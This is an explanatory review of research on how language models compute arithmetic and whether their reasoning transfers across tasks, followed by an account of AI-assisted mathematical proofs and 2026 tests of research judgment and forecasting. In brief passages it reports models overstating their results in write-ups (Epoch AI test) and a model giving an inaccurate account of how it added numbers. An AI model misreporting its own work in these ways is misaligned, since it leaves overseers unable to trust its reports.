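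Suppose a probe can tell from a model's activations whether a word problem about 5 + 7 involves apples or buses. The activations must contain that information, but the model may not use it to add. If researchers replace the activations for apples with those for buses and the answer is still 12, the addition probably doesn't depend on which object the problem mentions. If they replace the activations for 7 with those for 8 and the answer becomes 13, the model was using the activations for the number.

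### Subtracting 68 from 226

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models had to complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. To find the neurons that affected the answers, the researchers replaced activations with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the smaller of two Llama 3 models, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to get most problems right.

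Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded strongly to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made answers in that range more probable. The table combines that rule with two invented ones to show how 158 could become the most probable answer.

| Rule | 157 | 158 | 168 | 188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
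| Result leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total support | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

None of the rules gives the answer alone, but together they favour 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to from 95% to an average of 66%. Accuracy usually fell less on other sums.

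The models had therefore neither memorised every answer nor learned the procedure taught in school. Each rule still covers many cases. For example, a rule for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 covers about 26,000 problems using whole numbers up to 1,000. A model with enough of these rules can therefore solve problems that were not in its training data. But the rules are specific to arithmetic, and some are narrower still, since about 45% of the neurons important for each of the four operations were not important for the other three.

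The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, so the model may divide the work differently. Llama 3 also processes a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes working digit by digit harder. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of components for different digit positions, and says researchers still lack a unified account of how models do basic arithmetic.

### The same feature in sums and citations

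In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", which are easier to interpret. They then tested their explanations by changing activations in the original model.

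To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other found the last digit, using the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as children learn to do in school.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that don't look like sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, the model had to predict when an observation that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end. In a list of references, it had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal's numbering puts volume 0 in 1959, so the answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

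This is good evidence that one small part of the model does the same job in very different contexts. But Lindsey and colleagues' method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies mostly agree about how the models add. A rough estimate and a rule about last digits are both rules of thumb, and neither study found the addition procedure taught in school. Unlike the other study, Nikankin and colleagues' study used only bare sums, so its results couldn't show whether the same neurons also work in other contexts.

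Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for arithmetic in different formats. They identified the important neurons separately for bare sums, word problems and Python code, and found that a small group was important in all three formats. Disabling this group badly damaged arithmetic in every format, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

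In a further experiment, they took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They concluded that the failures came from a shared mechanism being in the wrong state. The result doesn't establish this, because these neurons are in the later layers, where the answer may already be present, so copying their activations may have only copied the answer.

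Sharing can also be less literal. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B, a Google model, sums as text and as images. They found combinations of activations that they could swap to change the answer. The combinations found with text had only 53.2% of the normal effect on images of the same kind of sum, but 91.4% after a rotation and a change of scale. The two formats seem to represent numbers in the same arrangement but at a different angle and scale, so a process that reads one could not read the other without converting it.

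A general procedure can also be made of narrow parts. Children who learn long multiplication follow one procedure for all numbers, but rely on memorised times tables at every step. A reasoning model could likewise follow a general procedure in its written working while using rules of thumb to produce each line. The studies by Nikankin and Naganna cover only answers given without written steps, so they don't show how a reasoning model solves a long problem.

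### Tracing answers to training documents

Instead of looking at activations, researchers can ask which training documents made an answer more likely. Removing each document and retraining the model would take far too long, so they estimate the effect with influence functions. For a document $z$ and an answer $q$, the influence is

$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting a text, and $\nabla L$ describes how that error changes with each parameter. The influence is positive if parameter changes that help the model predict the document also help it predict the answer. $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how sensitive the model's overall error is to different parameter changes.

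Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the models' answers to factual and mathematical questions. The 500 most influential documents for each factual question contained the answer in 55% of cases with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger.

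The influential documents for mathematics often showed a method instead. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 documents included an explanation of how to calculate it, as a formula or computer code. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, which had different numbers, but not other kinds of mathematical question. The models seem to have learned methods that work for many problems of one kind, which is more general than recalling answers but much less general than one skill for all reasoning.

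The ranked documents were only a small sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. They think this is unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to steps in 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and the documents with those answers were not among the most influential.

The later study *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. High-scoring documents were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. A document could therefore rank highly for a slope question because of, say, its layout. Ruis and colleagues had partly checked for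 this with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no shared influence among them.

Training experiments can test the idea more directly. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learned better from language, code and mathematics when they first trained on abstract data generated by simple algorithms. This data is very different from a web page about slopes, but the result suggests that practice with abstract procedures can help in other areas.

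### A probe that works on other tasks

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) looked for something shared among 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic, tracking objects and understanding jokes. They used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each model first solved a problem in written steps, and the researchers saved its activations at every step. They then repeated the question, told the model to answer immediately, and inserted one set of saved activations. For each task, they trained a probe to distinguish the sets that led to the correct answer from those that did not.

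For both models, a probe trained on one task did better than chance on another in 587 of 600 pairs. The table shows the average probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen successful set of activations higher than an unsuccessful one, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Probe tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same task | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Another task of the same type | 0.71 | 0.67 |
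| A task of a different type | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The count of 587 pairs overstates the result, because a pair counts even if the probe is only slightly better than chance. The average across different types is well below the average within a task. Transfer to and from arithmetic was especially weak in Llama, at 0.55 to 0.63. The pairs are also not independent, since they all come from the same 25 tasks.

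The probes may have detected part of a shared reasoning process, or something simpler, such as whether the model had nearly finished its written solution. The answer is more likely to be available by then. Even if the probes detected information about reasoning, their success doesn't show that the model uses that information.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also pushed Llama's activations in a direction calculated separately for each question, which raised its accuracy on immediate answers from 46% to 85%. But they used the correct answers to calculate these directions, so the directions may have contained the answers. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. That isn't strong evidence against a shared process either, because averaging over questions with different answers could remove most of what made each direction useful.

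### Disabling the shared part

The most direct test is to find a part of the model that seems to be shared across tasks, disable it, and see which tasks the model can no longer do. Suppose researchers find the part using arithmetic problems. The table shows what they should expect under three explanations.

| What the part does | Arithmetic | Legal reasoning | Grammar and factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
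| Arithmetic only | Falls | Holds up | Holds up |
| Reasoning in many subjects | Falls | Falls | Holds up |
| Something every task needs, such as reading the prompt | Falls | Falls | Falls |

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks, they found the most important 0.1% of neurons, disabled them, and tested the model on the other tasks. The formal reasoning tasks included arithmetic, logic and computer code.

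| Neurons disabled | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same area | Loss of accuracy in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Arithmetic and code thus share important neurons, but formal reasoning shares few with reasoning about objects or people. This counts against the idea that every kind of reasoning relies mainly on the same neurons. Han and colleagues point out that the human brain also has largely separate networks for these kinds of reasoning, so a similar result in a person would not normally lead anyone to deny that they can reason in general.

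The test could also have missed a shared process. Han and colleagues identified important neurons by comparing two versions of each problem, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and looking for activations that differed. A neuron that helped the model plan its solution might activate identically in both versions and so score zero.

A researcher could also find one shared mechanism or many separate ones in the same model, depending on how much they disable at a time. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) disabled whole components containing many neurons in smaller models. With one of their two methods for choosing components, disabling those for an unrelated task did almost as much damage as disabling those for the task itself. With single neurons, the damage was much more specific. Li and Subramani also disabled random components of the same kind and number, which usually did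 less damage, but this control doesn't show whether the shared components do any reasoning or just something that every task needs.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) changed a model's parameters instead of its activations, removing the components most associated with memorised text. The model got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but not at general logical reasoning. By this test, arithmetic depends more than logic does on narrowly used parts of the model, so studies of arithmetic may make models look less general than they are.

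A more convincing experiment would search for the shared part using several kinds of reasoning, then test it on kinds left out of the search. It would include problems with written steps and use grammar and factual recall as controls. Researchers would also replace the part's activations with those from a different problem and predict the new answer in advance, as with the change from 1995 to 1998. The prediction matters because many kinds of damage can make a model fail, but few would make it give a particular wrong answer. These experiments require access to a model's activations, so only the developer of a system like GPT-6 Astra can run them or let others do so.

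## Open problems solved by AI in 2026: new answers in a well-practised field

Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the AI model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis was internal to Anthropic. People outside the company can't examine the model, so they have to argue from what it achieved to how generally it reasons.

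The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for numbers $s$ greater than 1 is

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}.$$

The product on the right has one factor for each prime number, so facts about the function lead to facts about the primes. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. Apart from some well-understood cases, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the real part of these other zeros is always ½. If he was right, a standard formula for the number of primes up to $x$ is never wrong by much more than $\sqrt{x}\log x$.

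### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Levent Alpöge described the work in a letter that Mowshowitz quotes. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a similar problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. If each solution accounts for 10 of them, there are at most 10 solutions.

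Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding case in the real problem. They replaced the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum of length $X$. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that Claude had tens of ideas as surprising as this one. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

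On 20 November Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. His draft in ordinary mathematical prose had passed 250,000 pages, and he called it unreadable.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Every step of a proof can be valid even if the theorem it proves is not the intended one, so the statement also had to be checked. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matched it. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, then accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules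 compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### Yang–Mills theory and fluids

In late October OpenAI announced an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November.

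Nobody had a ready-made statement for OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory to match. Five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak, because it did not quite establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed those too. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. People therefore contributed much of the foundation as well as the final judgment about what the proof had shown.

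AI systems also solved problems about the equations of fluid flow. In September, OpenAI proved that a fluid's speed can become infinite in finite time when an outside force pushes it. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved the same thing without the outside force. Tao says their proof follows one of the routes mathematicians had expected to work, finding an approximate solution numerically and then proving that an exact one lies nearby.

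### Why memorisation cannot explain the proofs

A model cannot recall a proof that nobody has written. The nearest thing to an exception is a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Masullo had shared the draft with other mathematicians months earlier. But Mowshowitz describes it as a distinct approach, and Masullo says it is far from ready.

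Training on a close variant doesn't explain the Riemann proof well either. A model that had seen a variant of a school arithmetic problem could reuse its steps with new numbers. Stepanov's argument is a kind of variant of the proof, but mathematicians had known it for more than fifty years without managing to adapt it to whole numbers, so adapting it took more than reusing its steps.

The results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat or lightly edit what they have read. They are much weaker evidence of reasoning in domains the model was not trained on. The theorem was new, but the model had almost certainly practised proving theorems a great deal. A system with excellent mathematical skills and poor judgment about everything else could have found the same proof.

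### Recombining known methods

In March, Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of links between number theory and the study of symmetry.

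Zador compared the Riemann proof with four other proofs in Lean, three of them found by people. He assigned each file in each proof to one of 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others. It also had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, at 29%. He suggests that Claude succeeded by searching widely, much as Deep Blue won at chess by searching deeply.

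Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that he made the map automatically. The Riemann proof is also very long, which gives it more chances to touch any given field. 王 (2026), in *全球数学界继续用AI攻克黎曼猜想*, relays a *Science* report that Luke Sernau of Anthropic had cut the proof's code to 300,000 lines by 25 November. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said that the model had taken long and pointless detours in places. It would be worth redrawing the map for the shorter version.

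The comparison with Deep Blue also understates what the search required. If there are 10 plausible moves at each of 50 steps, there are $10^{50}$ possible arguments, too many for any computer to try, so a system has to judge which ones are promising. People also do most of their mathematics by recombining known methods, so it would be odd to object that a system did only that. Carrying a method into a field where nobody had made it work is far transfer, at least within mathematics.

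Who saw the connection matters more. Alpöge pointed Claude to the situation that matched the simplified one, a much more specific hint than Gick and Holyoak gave their students. The proof shows that Claude could develop an analogy with extraordinary skill once it had been pointed to it. It is weaker evidence that Claude would have found the analogy alone. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through an AI proof of a weaker statement, that the zeros keep a fixed distance from the edges of the region between 0 and 1. Proofs that people understand this well are the best place to look for ideas that came from the model.

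### Failed attempts and automatic checking

Anthropic reported in August that Claude could not resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a related result while trying. All 650 ideas from the first session failed. In the second, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, downloaded 54 research papers, and produced a theorem about what proportion of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the line where the hypothesis places all of them.

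A correct proof remains correct however many other problems the system failed to solve, but those failures affect how well we can expect it to do on the next problem. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. If it had tried 1,000 problems, its success rate would be 71%. If it had tried 100,000, the rate would be 0.7%, and the 706 would mostly be problems that happened to suit the model. The mathematician Emily Riehl called the lack of transparency around the Riemann discovery unsettling, and one reason to agree with her is that outsiders can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems were tried.

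Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that it used to be reasonable to ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He says this objection no longer works for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named that problem in advance as a warning sign. This is a good point, similar to the argument for preregistration. Naming the problem in advance rules out choosing an easy target after the fact, but the AI could still have made thousands of attempts at the problem.

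Automatic checking makes thousands of attempts useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 5,000 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%.$$

Lean would immediately identify the handful of correct proofs. Suppose instead that a human reviewer checks the attempts, recognising every correct one but also accepting 1% of the bad ones. The reviewer would accept about 5 correct attempts and 50 wrong ones, so only about 1 in 11 accepted answers would be right. The model is equally able in both cases, but only the case with Lean leads to a famous result. Lean also checks intermediate results, so a system can build on each one without carrying an early mistake through the rest of the argument.

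Mathematics is therefore an unusually favourable field. It has a huge literature, its rules don't change, and a program can recognise success.

### Tests of research judgment and forecasting

Few other fields have all these advantages. The table compares the mathematical results with four tests from the second half of 2026. Its middle column gives a rough judgment of how a system or its developer can find out whether an answer is good.

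| Task | How to check an answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proving open theorems | A program, almost at once | Solved problems that no person had |
| Choosing AI experiments | Run them, at some cost | 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts |
| Inventing a training method | Run it, at some cost | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
| Forecasting events | Wait for the event | Roughly level with professionals |
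| Judging safety proposals | Ask experts | 60% agreement at best, against 77% for people |

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or person designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill can't explain the differences. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Eight tasks is a small number, and people used to plentiful computing power may not be in the habit of saving it, but the best human attempt is a demanding comparison.

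Models did much worse at inventing a method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked them to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are contaminated.

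This was a hard test, and it covered only one method. Researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that work, so the models were compared with a success selected from an unknown number of failed human attempts. Most individual researchers would probably have failed too. Giving the same task and budget to people who had not heard of the method would provide a useful comparison.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

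With 92 pairs, someone who tossed a coin would usually score between 40% and 60%:

$$50\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 50\% \pm 10\%.$$

Even the best score in August was barely distinguishable from guessing, and the drop in November may not be a real decline. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to attribute to chance. Testing about 400 pairs would reduce the margin of error to 5 points. The labels are also opinions, and people matched them only about three-quarters of the time. A model that disagrees with the experts is probably wrong more often than they are, but this test can't confirm it. Tracking which proposals led to useful research would be slower but much more convincing.

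In forecasting, AI systems have nearly caught up with professionals. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest no AI had won before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about 20 points in spring 2025.

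Forecasting questions cover many subjects, and no model can have memorised the outcome of an event that hasn't happened. But developers can train models on old questions whose answers are known, so forecasting is more like mathematics than it looks. A model that forecasts well on average can also make large mistakes. Mowshowitz describes a Claude model that gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being solved within a 40-day window and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. People did not expect a solution either, and expert forecasters had put the chance of anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10%.

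### Is the reasoning tied to knowledge?

The ARC Prize Foundation holds that models reason well only in domains where they have enough knowledge and where training can use checkable answers. On this view, the mathematical results show what a system can do when it has plenty of both. Williams describes a world that might result, in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

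The opposing view is that a system strong at mathematics, software and forecasting already has what people normally mean by general ability. On this view, its weak spots don't count against it, because human experts have them too. A great number theorist may be bad at judging grant proposals, but people still accept that she can reason.

That comparison supports the opposing view less than it seems to. A number theorist's abilities are uneven largely because she has spent her time on number theory. A language model has been trained on text about almost everything, including a great deal of AI research, so lack of exposure is a less convincing explanation for its unevenness. But reading about a skill is different from practising it with feedback, and models have had far more feedback on proofs than on research proposals.

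The foundation's theory can explain any success if its defenders decide that a domain had "enough knowledge" only after a model succeeds in it. The foundation did make a prediction about its games, which were meant to need hardly any knowledge, but Astra's results went against it. The tests above don't fit the theory neatly either. The models in Epoch AI's test did badly, even though a training method is checkable and the literature on training is large. In forecasting, where answers take months to check, the bots drew level. The failure on safety proposals fits best, since that field is young and has no automatic checker.

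In a fairer test, researchers would first rank a set of fields by how much has been written about them and how easily a program can check the answers. They would then track several generations of models on new questions from each field. The foundation's view would gain support if scores kept rising in mathematics and software but stayed flat in the lowest-ranked fields, or if a weak field improved only after a developer built a checker for it and trained on the results.

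The opposing view would gain support if a model improved at the bottom of the ranking without such training. Suppose a developer trained a model further on mathematics alone, and its agreement with experts on 400 new pairs of safety proposals rose from 55% to 75%, while a control copy given the same amount of other training stayed at 55%. Knowledge of safety research could not explain the difference, because both copies would have the same knowledge. It would also be informative to repeat Epoch AI's experiment with several methods that people invented after the model's training ended, and with human researchers working under the same budget. If the model matched those researchers on most of the methods, it would be hard to maintain that it can only search areas that others have already defined.
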